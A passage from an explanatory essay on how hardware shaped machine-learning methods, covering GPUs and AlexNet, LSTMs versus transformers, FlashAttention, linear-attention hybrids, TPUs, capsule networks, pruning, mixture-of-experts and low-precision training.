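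Google, meanwhile, had enough money to train a large network on CPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines to train a network of about a billion parameters. The training images were unlabelled, but some of the network's units learned to respond to faces and cats. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment on three servers in a couple of days. Each server had four GTX 680 cards and two quad-core processors, for a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. Hooker's count of "two CPU cores and four GPUs" is too low.

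Coates and colleagues had to adapt the network to the chip. In the original design, each unit took input from its own patch of the image, and their first code ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of over a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared a patch, so that each block could be computed as an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the speed rose to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s. The unit that best detected faces distinguished them from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. A network six times larger did slightly worse, at 86.5%. More computing power did not help much with this method, which learned without labels.

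### Re-running the network of 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt LeCun's network to see how much 33 years of progress would improve it. The original had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training it had taken three days, but the rebuilt network trained on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster. A modern data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop's CPU, because the network was tiny and took one example at a time. The original data no longer exists, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection. The rebuilt network had an error rate of 4.09% on the test set, or 82 mistakes, compared with the 5.00% LeCun's team had reported.

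Karpathy then kept the data fixed and changed the method:

- A modern way of measuring error, with a modern training algorithm, cut the mistakes to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to a pixel cut them to 43.
- Randomly switching units off during training (called dropout) and using a simpler activation function, the ReLU, cut them to 32, or 1.59%.

More data also helped. With 50,000 images and the old method, the network made 54 mistakes (2.74%). New methods and more data together reduced the number of mistakes to 24 (1.25%). Extra passes over the original data with the old method made little difference.

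On this evidence, better methods mattered most and more data came second, while computing power alone hardly mattered. But both improvements required more computing power. The new methods needed 80 passes over the data instead of 23, about 3.5 times the work. The larger dataset needed 100 passes over nearly seven times as many images, about 30 times the work, which would have taken the Sun-4 three months. Finding the improvements also takes computing power. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, while LeCun's team would have waited days for each result.

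The experiment is also weak evidence about photographs. Reading digits is easy enough for a tiny network, and Karpathy judged each change on the same 2,007 test images, which may make the later results look better than they are. Replacing the old activation function with the ReLU gave no substantial gain on its own in his network. In the AlexNet paper, a larger network reached a given training error six times as fast with the ReLU. Some methods are clearly useful only in networks too large for the hardware of 1989.

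### How much of the delay was hardware?

Training AlexNet meant processing about 7.7 × 10¹⁶ connections, based on 0.7 billion per image and 90 passes over 1.2 million images. The table shows how long other machines would need to do the same work at the speeds above. The estimates leave out memory limits, and most of the older machines could not have held the network or the photographs. The 2009 speeds come from deep belief networks, so they are only roughly comparable.

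| Year | Machine | Connections per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Warp | 17 million | 140 years |
| 1989 | Sun-4 workstation | 40,000 | 60,000 years |
| 1989 | GF11, 356 processors | 900 million | 2.7 years |
| 2005 | Pentium 4, tuned library | 155 million | 16 years |
| 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 233 million | 10 years |
| 2009 | Dual-core CPU, best rate | 1.4 billion | 21 months |
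| 2009 | GeForce GTX 280 | 26 billion | 5 weeks |
| 2012 | Two GeForce GTX 580s | 150 billion | 6 days |

The GF11 of 1989 was nearly four times as fast as a gaming card from 2005, so suitable parallel hardware already existed, but hardly anyone could use it. The 2005 card did nearly 10,000 times as much training per dollar as Warp, not counting the cost of the rest of the PC. Most of that improvement came from computing in general getting cheaper, since an ordinary Pentium did nearly as well. GPUs pulled well ahead of CPUs only between 2005 and 2009, and the breakthroughs followed within about three years.

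Without GPUs, AlexNet might have come around 2018 to 2020 instead of 2012. At a doubling in speed every eighteen months to two years, ordinary processors would have needed about six to eight and a half years to make up GPUs' 19-fold speed advantage. The wait could have been longer, since the speed of single CPU cores had nearly stopped rising by the mid-2000s. A rich company could have got there sooner by buying more CPUs, as Google did.

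The same calculation gives a rough limit on how long the wrong kind of chip delayed the field. If cheap chips with this advantage had always been on sale, researchers could have afforded AlexNet's training around 2004 to 2006. So poor hardware fit accounts for perhaps a third of the 23 years between LeCun's network and AlexNet. For most of the rest, no affordable computer was fast enough.

Waiting for data might have used up some of those saved years. Labelled pictures were scarce before ImageNet appeared in 2009, and ImageNet depended on the web for photographs and on thousands of online workers for labels. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes a collection of millions of small web images that lacked reliable labels. But researchers with faster machines would have had more reason to collect labelled photographs earlier.

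ImageNet was not enough by itself, either. Every entrant in the contest had the same photographs, and the winners of 2010 and 2011, which did not use deep networks, still had error rates of 28% and 26%. In machine translation, the data came well before the hardware. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), Google was already training a translation system's language model on two trillion words in 2007, using simple counts of word sequences. Neural networks overtook such systems only in the following decade, and Saphra and colleagues say new hardware made this possible. But the winning networks also had a new design, so this case does not separate the effect of hardware from that of design.

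New methods explain the timing less well than graphics chips do. Ciresan's group set its 2010 record with backpropagation from the 1980s, and in 2011 one of its networks beat human volunteers at recognising traffic signs. AlexNet needed the ReLU and dropout to do as well as it did, but both are small changes that someone with enough computing power to test them could have found earlier.

GPUs also sped up a rival method, so neural networks did not win only because their rivals could not use the chips. Despite the doubts of Steinkraus and colleagues, other researchers had support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008, with training 9 to 35 times as fast as on a CPU, a gain similar to that for neural networks. But the training time of standard support vector machines grows faster than the number of examples, and they do not learn their own features from raw pixels. Neural networks could therefore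 make better use of a million photographs.

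## Did transformers win because they suit graphics chips?

Nearly every large language model today is a transformer or a close relative of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design to replace recurrent networks, which then led the field in translation and language modelling. Transformers may have won because they fit the hardware better, keeping a GPU busier so that the same chip gets through more training in an hour, or because they learn more from each operation, which would help on any machine.

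### How the two networks read a text

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. The most successful design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. For token t, it combines the token's own vector x with its previous output h:

- gates: i, f, o = σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)
- new content: g = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)
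- memory: cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g
- output: hₜ = o·tanh(cₜ)

Each of i, f, o and g has its own weight matrices W and U. The function σ maps numbers into the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps them into −1 to 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, i how much new content to add, and o how much to pass on. A chip can compute Wx for every token in advance, but it cannot compute Uh for a token until it has finished the previous one. A text of T tokens therefore takes T sequential steps, and the backward pass of training takes another T.

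A transformer has no state to hand along. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are vectors that the network computes with three weight matrices. The network compares a token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d numbers in each key, the operation is

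attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

During training the whole text is already known, so the chip can work on all T tokens at once, provided the program hides later tokens from earlier ones. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. But QKᵀ has T² entries, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work of computing them.

### One layer on an H100

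Suppose an LSTM layer is 4,096 numbers wide and an H100 trains it on 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each. The layer's four U matrices have 67 million weights in total, as many as the single matrix in the earlier roofline example. They don't fit in the chip's 50-megabyte cache, so the chip has to load them again at each of the 2,048 token positions. Each load takes 40 microseconds, while the arithmetic for all 32 texts takes about 4 microseconds.

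An attention layer of the same width also has 67 million weights, in its matrices for queries, keys, values and output. The chip loads them once and applies them to all 65,536 tokens together. The table gives the roofline limits for the forward pass.

| Layer | Operations, trillions | Shortest time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, W matrices | 8.8 | 9 ms | 100% |
| LSTM, U matrices | 8.8 | 82 ms | 11% |
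| LSTM, whole layer | 17.6 | 91 ms | 20% |
| Attention, scores written to memory | 11.0 | 21 ms | 52% |
| Attention, scores kept on the chip | 11.0 | 11 ms | 100% |

The gap widens for longer texts, even though the number of operations in attention grows with T². If the same 65,536 tokens form one text, the attention layer needs 79 trillion operations, 4.5 times as many as the LSTM. It can still finish in 80 milliseconds, while the LSTM needs 2.6 seconds.

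The LSTM would reach nearly full speed if the chip processed about 300 texts at once. But as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, training on long texts takes a lot of memory, which limits how many fit on the chip. Spreading a batch over many chips also leaves each chip with fewer texts.

### The translation results of 2017

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) mainly criticized recurrent networks for their "inherently sequential nature". It also made an argument unrelated to chips, which is that links between distant words are easier to learn when the signal takes a shorter path. In a recurrent network, a signal between two words 100 places apart has to pass through 100 updates, whereas attention connects them in one step.

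Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation, using one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model trained in 12 hours and the big model in 3.5 days. They compared the transformer with GNMT (Google's LSTM system) and ConvS2S (a convolutional network, which can also process all the words at once), using BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones.

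| Model | English–German BLEU | Cost, FLOP | English–French BLEU | Cost, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

These figures measure chip time, converted into operations. Both transformer figures equal the training time multiplied by eight chips and by 9.5 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a P100's peak speed, so they include time when the arithmetic units sat idle. The layer sizes imply that a training step of the base model needed about 9.5 trillion operations. Each step took 0.4 seconds on the eight chips, so each chip averaged around 31% of the assumed 9.5 trillion FLOP/s. Without a similar estimate for GNMT, we can't tell from the table whether the transformer learned more per operation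 or just wasted less chip time.

The comparison with ConvS2S is more useful because both networks are parallel. The base transformer beat ConvS2S by two points on German translation with a third of the chip time, so parallelism alone does not explain why transformers won.

Hardware fit may even have mattered less in 2017 than it did later. Each training batch held about 25,000 tokens in each language, or around 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens, which works out to 125 per chip. A P100 could move about 0.73 terabytes a second, so at 4 bytes per number it needed only about 26 sentences at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. An LSTM could therefore have come fairly close to full speed on such short texts, though not on an H100 with texts of thousands of tokens.

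When researchers later trained transformers and LSTMs with equal computation, the transformers performed better, and their lead was wider in larger training runs. So transformers beat LSTMs both because they used the chips more fully and because they learned more from each operation.

### FlashAttention

The transformer did not fit GPUs perfectly at first, either. The usual program computed all the attention scores, wrote them to memory, read them back for the softmax, wrote the results, and read those back to multiply them by V. If the layer in the H100 example is split into 32 attention heads, each computing its own scores, the scores fill 8.6 gigabytes. Moving that much data four times takes 10 milliseconds, nearly five times as long as the arithmetic.

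Tri Dao, then at Stanford University, and colleagues removed most of this traffic in 2022 with a kernel called FlashAttention. It cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units and finishes each block there. A softmax needs the sum over a whole row of scores before it can assign any weight, so FlashAttention keeps a running sum and a running maximum for each row and rescales its earlier results whenever a new block changes the maximum. The output is unchanged, but the full grid of scores never goes to main memory. For the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the scores because that is quicker than loading them.

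In one test on an NVIDIA A100, FlashAttention raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. With FlashAttention, the language model GPT-2 trained about three times as fast as with a popular open-source program, and about 1.7 times as fast as with NVIDIA's own tuned code. Researchers had to redo the work for later chips. The second version reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed, and a third, in 2024, reached 75%.

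*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) lists FlashAttention among the techniques prompted by the memory access patterns of GPUs and TPUs. A transformer splits easily into independent pieces, so engineers could improve its fit to the hardware without changing what the network computes, whereas improving the LSTM's fit would have required changing the network itself.

### Recurrence that trains in parallel

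The obstacle in an LSTM is that the old output passes through σ and tanh at every step, so two steps do not combine into one simple step. They do combine if the update is linear. Take hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where a and b depend on the current token but not on h. Applying step 1 and then step 2 gives

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a scan, handles 2,048 tokens in a few dozen rounds at most.

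Albert Gu and Tri Dao built their Mamba network on such a scan in 2023. Mamba can selectively keep or discard information at each token, which earlier linear designs did poorly. Its state is much larger than its input and output, so writing every intermediate state to the GPU's main memory would have made it slow. Their kernel expands the state only in the chip's fast memory, runs the scan there and writes out the final outputs. It ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan, and was faster than FlashAttention-2 on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens. But a scan makes little use of a GPU's matrix-multiplication units, so Dao and Gu reorganised the calculation around matrix multiplication for Mamba-2 in 2024, which made the core layer two to eight times as fast.

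Linear attention is a transformer's attention without the softmax, and it can be computed as a recurrence. The output for token t is the sum of (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ over the tokens up to t. This sum equals Sₜᵀqₜ, where the matrix S is updated at each token by Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ. The network can therefore keep one matrix of fixed size instead of every key and value. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) formally states that a linear-attention layer of width d is a recurrent layer with a state of d² + d numbers.

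Plain linear attention only ever adds to its memory. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of software for running language models, gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Asked where he lives, the network is likely to return a blend of the two. The delta rule corrects this by looking up what the matrix already holds for a key and writing only the difference:

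Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here β sets how much of the old entry to replace. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, adds a gate that makes old entries fade.

Engineers train these networks in chunks of, say, 64 tokens. Within a chunk, the chip does the work as matrix multiplication, much as in ordinary attention. Only the state passes from one chunk to the next, so a text of 2,048 tokens takes 32 sequential steps. To make this run faster, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, changed how its network discards old information. According to SGLang, Kimi K3 always keeps at least 0.67% of each entry in the state at each token. This limit keeps the numbers within a range that lets every part of the calculation run as dense matrix multiplication.

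### Recurrent and hybrid models against transformers

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how much a model learns per operation. It compares 292 transformers with 380 models of xLSTM, which descends from the LSTM but trains in parallel. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every level of computation, xLSTM predicted text better than the transformers did (it reached a lower loss). The comparison counts operations instead of hours, so the result does not depend on how well either design fits a GPU.

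At a given size, the best transformer and the best xLSTM had about the same loss. xLSTM had the advantage because attention takes more operations, so the same compute budget can train a larger xLSTM. Beck and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on tasks, and they compared xLSTM with an older style of transformer based on Llama 2. All five work at the Linz university institute or the company that developed xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM.

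Low average loss can also hide a model's weakness at particular tasks. A purely recurrent model has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size state, so it struggles to copy a passage or look up a detail from far back. For example, one linear-attention head in Kimi K3 has keys of 128 numbers, so it can hold at most 128 entries without some overlap between them. Transformers struggle instead with tasks that require following a changing state step by step, such as running a computer program.

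Most recent designs therefore mix linear and full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that three to six linear layers for every full-attention layer gave a practical balance between memory use and quality. The tests covered only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared much larger models, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. It used the same 1.4 trillion tokens to train a full-attention model and a hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The hybrid did better on most tests, though many of the margins were small.

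| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (finding details in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

A smaller experiment in *Kimi Linear* varied the ratio of linear to full attention layers. On new text, the hybrid with three linear layers per full attention layer had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 5.65. Full attention alone scored 5.77, and a hybrid with fifteen linear layers per full attention layer scored slightly worse, at 5.82.

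Moonshot designed the winning layer, but an independent comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters to match Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. The hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in place of the three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers that attend only to nearby tokens. It reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so needing fewer tokens saved time as well as operations.

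The gains were not uniform. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code, 17.1 against 19.6, and caught up only after further training. When Merrill and colleagues extended both models to long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER with 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. With a newer method, the hybrid scored 85.0. Part of its lead may arise because most of Olmo 3's layers can use only nearby tokens. The two models also differed in a few training settings.

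Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, also combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. Alibaba reported that it cost less than a tenth as much to train as the older Qwen3-32B and handled texts above 32,000 tokens more than ten times as fast. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from recurrence, because Qwen3-Next is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

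By 2026 the largest open models included hybrids. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026 and kept those 69 layers in K3.1 Pro that November. Moonshot's product site, Kimi (2026), reports a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over K3's predecessor, but that comes from several changes together. At its release, K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose designs are not public.

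### Why generating text favours recurrence

Parallelism helps a transformer little when it generates text, because it has to generate each token before it can start on the next, just as a recurrent network does. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, it stores them in a KV cache, and the chip reads the whole cache for every new token.

Batching lets one read of the weights serve many users, but each user has a separate cache. In ordinary attention with 2-byte numbers, the chip does about 1 FLOP for every byte of cache it reads, far below the 295 that an H100 needs to be fully busy. A recurrent layer reads a state that stays the same size however long the text is.

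Merrill and colleagues calculate the memory that one layer needs for a text of 32,000 tokens. Ordinary attention takes 512 megabytes, a version whose heads share keys and values takes 128, and Gated DeltaNet takes about 1.

Kimi K3, for example, has 24 attention layers and 69 linear layers. On each GPU, according to SGLang, the attention layers store about 27 kilobytes per token, even after compression, while the linear layers need a fixed 54 megabytes per request. At a million tokens, the total is about 27 gigabytes. If all 93 layers used attention, the total would be 105 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold. At the H100's bandwidth, reading this memory for each new token takes 8 milliseconds with the linear layers and would take 31 milliseconds with attention alone. The linear layers use less memory than attention would once a text passes about 700 tokens.

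Measured speeds follow the same pattern. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per token, against 11.48 for full attention. At 4,000 tokens, there was hardly any difference. Some of the gain at a million tokens comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests together. In tests by Beck and colleagues, the largest xLSTM produced each token faster than the smallest transformer after a prompt of 16,000 tokens.

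Recurrence has a smaller advantage in training, because both designs can then keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Recurrence saves the T² part of attention, which is small for short texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster at about 8,000 tokens, and developers do much of their training on texts no longer than that. Kimi Linear's main training, for example, used a length of 4,096 tokens.

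This balance has shifted as models have begun to write more. Models that reason at length produce many thousands of tokens per answer. In reinforcement learning, they also generate their own practice attempts, so slow generation also slows training. *Kimi Linear* gives this as a main reason for its design. The same chips that favoured attention when most of the work was training on short texts now give developers a reason to bring recurrence back.

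### Was recurrence held back or fairly beaten?

The LSTM lost to the transformer partly because of its small fixed memory and long signal paths, which would have been handicaps on any machine. It had already run on GPUs for years and led the field in translation, so unlike large neural networks before 2009, it did not fail for lack of a suitable chip.

The case for a hardware lottery is stronger for recurrence in general. Modern recurrent layers match or beat attention on many measures, but they arrived years after the transformer. By then, engineers had written fast kernels for attention, and any new design still starts without its own. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes a recurrent model that generates text four to five times as fast as a transformer but trains at half the speed of Gated DeltaNet. Its developers expect custom kernels to close part of the gap in training speed.

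Hardware and missing kernels explain only part of the delay. Linear attention could already train in parallel in 2020, but it did worse than ordinary attention even on short texts. It became competitive only after researchers added better gates and the delta rule, which improved its recall. The winning designs still keep some full attention, which they would not need if recurrence were simply better.

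The LSTM's nonlinear step is the clearest example of a method that lost out because of hardware. Each new state depends on the last in a way that no parallel scan can speed up. The step lets a network carry out long chains of dependent calculations, which ordinary attention does badly. Gated DeltaNet recovers some of this ability with a linear update, so the loss may be modest. Nobody knows how good a nonlinear recurrent network would be with as much training as a modern transformer, because the experiment would be extremely slow on today's chips. Linear recurrence escaped the feedback loop between chips and the algorithms they suit largely because researchers found a way to compute it as matrix multiplication.

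## Which ideas do today's AI chips hold back, and can software help them?

Researchers had to rewrite linear recurrence as matrix multiplication because accelerators do little else at full speed. The H100's matrix units reach 989 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but its ordinary arithmetic units, which handle almost everything else, reach only 67 teraFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. A method that does not break down into large, regular matrix multiplications either runs on the slower units or leaves most of the faster ones idle.

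### The TPU's grid of multipliers

Google built its TPU around matrix multiplication. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, whose main component is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Engineers call this grid a systolic array because numbers move through it in a steady beat.

*Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults* (2018) describes how a grid N multipliers wide computes its outputs. The chip first loads one weight into each multiplier, so each column holds all the weights for one output. In the first clock cycle, the top multiplier of the first column computes w₁₁a₁ and passes the result down. In the second cycle, the multiplier below adds w₁₂a₂, while the top multiplier of the second column multiplies a₁ by its own weight. After N cycles, the first output leaves the bottom of the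 first column, and the outputs of the other columns follow one cycle apart. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in all N columns.

A batch of B inputs takes 2N + B cycles. The batch needs BN² multiplications and the grid can do N² per cycle, so the grid's utilisation is B / (2N + B). With N at 256, feeding in more inputs without a break raises utilisation from 0.2% for a single input to 50% for 512 and 89% for 4,096. According to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs work in much the same way, except that they do not keep one matrix in place. They also work on smaller tiles, so they waste less on small matrices.

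The grid's fixed schedule makes it poorly suited to other work. A 4-by-4 matrix occupies only 16 of its 65,536 multipliers. If a program has to look up numbers at scattered addresses, the grid sits idle until they arrive. Branching is difficult too, because all the multipliers do the same thing in each cycle. Programs usually compute both branches for every input and discard one result. A GPU is a little more flexible. It runs threads in groups of 32, and a group runs both branches, one after the other, only when its threads need different ones.

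### Capsule networks

Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced the best-known version of capsule networks in 2017. A capsule is a group of units that represents one part of an object, such as the nose on a face. In a 2018 version, each capsule outputs a 4-by-4 matrix that describes the part's position and orientation. The network multiplies this matrix by a learned one to predict the position of the whole face. If the predictions from the nose, mouth and eyes agree, the capsule for the face becomes active. The network repeats this comparison, called routing, a few times.

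An ordinary convolution adds up its inputs' contributions straight away, so programmers can turn it into one large matrix multiplication. A capsule layer has to keep its inputs' predictions separate until it has compared them. Each prediction is a product of 4-by-4 matrices, so computing it can use at most 4 of the 256 rows in the TPU's grid, or 1.6% of the multipliers.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google ran into the problem while working on capsules, and described it in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Compilers that generate kernels automatically were unreliable. In one test on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, a 17-minute search produced a kernel that beat hand-written GPU code, but a full program has many kernels and this was only one. The fastest method they found was to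 build the capsule layer from operations already in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software libraries. This meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed.

Some of this slowdown was avoidable. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used one of the automatic compilers to make training 2.2 times as fast.

It is less clear that capsules deserved the effort. They did well on small tests, where the 2017 network got 0.25% of handwritten digits wrong, close to the record, and the 2018 version made 45% fewer errors than the previous best on a set of toy photographs. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were below 4%. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that routing often did worse than giving every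 connection the same strength. Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues argued in 2023 that capsule networks fail to scale because many capsules stop learning during training, which would happen on any chip. Slow hardware made capsules harder to improve, and researchers may have missed a better version, but the versions they tested also had problems that the hardware didn't cause.

### Deleting weights and skipping experts

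Pruning a trained network means setting some of its weights to zero. Researchers can often prune most of the weights with little loss of accuracy. A network with 90% of its weights at zero should need only a tenth of the multiplications.

But a matrix unit takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. To skip the zeros, a program has to store the position of each remaining weight and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. The ordinary units have to do this work. At the H100's listed speeds, those units take about 1.5 times as long to do a tenth of the arithmetic as the matrix units take to do all of it. Pruning has to remove more than 93% of the weights before it saves any time, and slow memory access raises that threshold. Pruning helps more with small batches, where memory bandwidth sets the speed. The 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in the roofline example fills 134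 megabytes. With a tenth of the weights left and 2 bytes to store each position, it fills 27 megabytes, so pruning can make the multiplication at most five times as fast.

NVIDIA's answer, starting with the A100 in 2020, was a fixed pattern in which at least two weights in every group of four have to be zero. The chip stores the other two with a 2-bit position for each, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications. This doubles the peak speed, but more zeros don't raise it further, because the chip does two multiplications per group even when none of the weights is important. The pattern also means that if three weights in a group are important, one of them still has to be set to zero.

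Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks instead of single weights. Each layer contains many separate networks, called experts, and a small router that scores every expert for each token x. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight based on its score. Each expert is an ordinary dense network. Once the program has gathered all the tokens for one expert, it can process them together as a large matrix multiplication. This keeps the matrix units busy, and the skipped experts require no arithmetic.

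*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token.

The saving depends on processing many tokens at once. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token shares, so the average expert receives one token in 32. An H100 needs a batch of about 300 tokens per expert to keep its matrix units busy, so the whole model needs roughly 9,500 tokens at a time. Training easily provides that many. Experts also take up memory while idle, and because they are spread over many chips, tokens have to move between chips.

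### Designing a model around the H800

That traffic was a particular problem for DeepSeek. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with American export rules. The links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The network between servers has about a quarter of the usable speed of the links within them.

A token whose eight experts are in eight different servers would have to cross this network eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 experts in each of eight servers and limited every token to experts in at most four of them. The token crosses the network once per server, and the faster links inside each server pass it on to the right chips. The limit halves the worst-case traffic, but a token cannot always go to its eight highest-scoring experts. V3 was still among the best open models of its time,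 so the restriction probably did little harm to its quality.

The links also affected other choices. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training, which is common on the H100 but needs fast connections. Up to 20 of the 132 processors on each H800 handled communication instead of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, even in the best case, the network would limit V3 to generating 67 tokens per second for each user. On NVIDIA's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Better links therefore make the same design, with many small experts, more attractive.

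### Fewer bits per number

Chips have also changed the number formats that networks use. Halving the number of bits halves the memory traffic and allows smaller multipliers, so more of them fit on a chip. The H100's peak speed doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The first TPU already used 8-bit integers, but only to run networks trained at higher precision. Training at low precision is harder because training adds up many tiny changes, which rounding can wipe out.

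According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model to train with 8-bit floating-point numbers. A standard 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so it covers a limited range. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so an unusually large value could reduce precision only within its own block. Each block contained 128 numbers for the data passing through the network and 128 by 128 for the weights. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%.

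The H800 could not apply the scaling factors inside its matrix units, so the program had to keep moving partial results to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, supports block scaling directly.

DeepSeek had less success with its own format, LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, its 8-bit version trained more accurately than the standard 8-bit formats. But the GPU was slow at converting numbers to logarithms and back, which could add 50–100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek dropped the format. This is a small but unusually clear case of a hardware lottery, because the same engineers measured both how much the idea improved accuracy and how much the lack of a conversion circuit slowed it down.

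Developers are moving to 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips process fastest. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. It scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, the same as an 8-bit version. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that year with most of their weights in 4 bits.

### Moving software between chips

A researcher whose idea runs badly on one chip could try another, but the software may not work there. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, (2023) tested whether three popular libraries work on different chips: PyTorch, which Meta created, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. They took about 65 functions from each library, including the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest, and ran the libraries' own tests on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. The table counts a function as failing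 if any of its tests failed.

| Library | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU | Slower on TPU than on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
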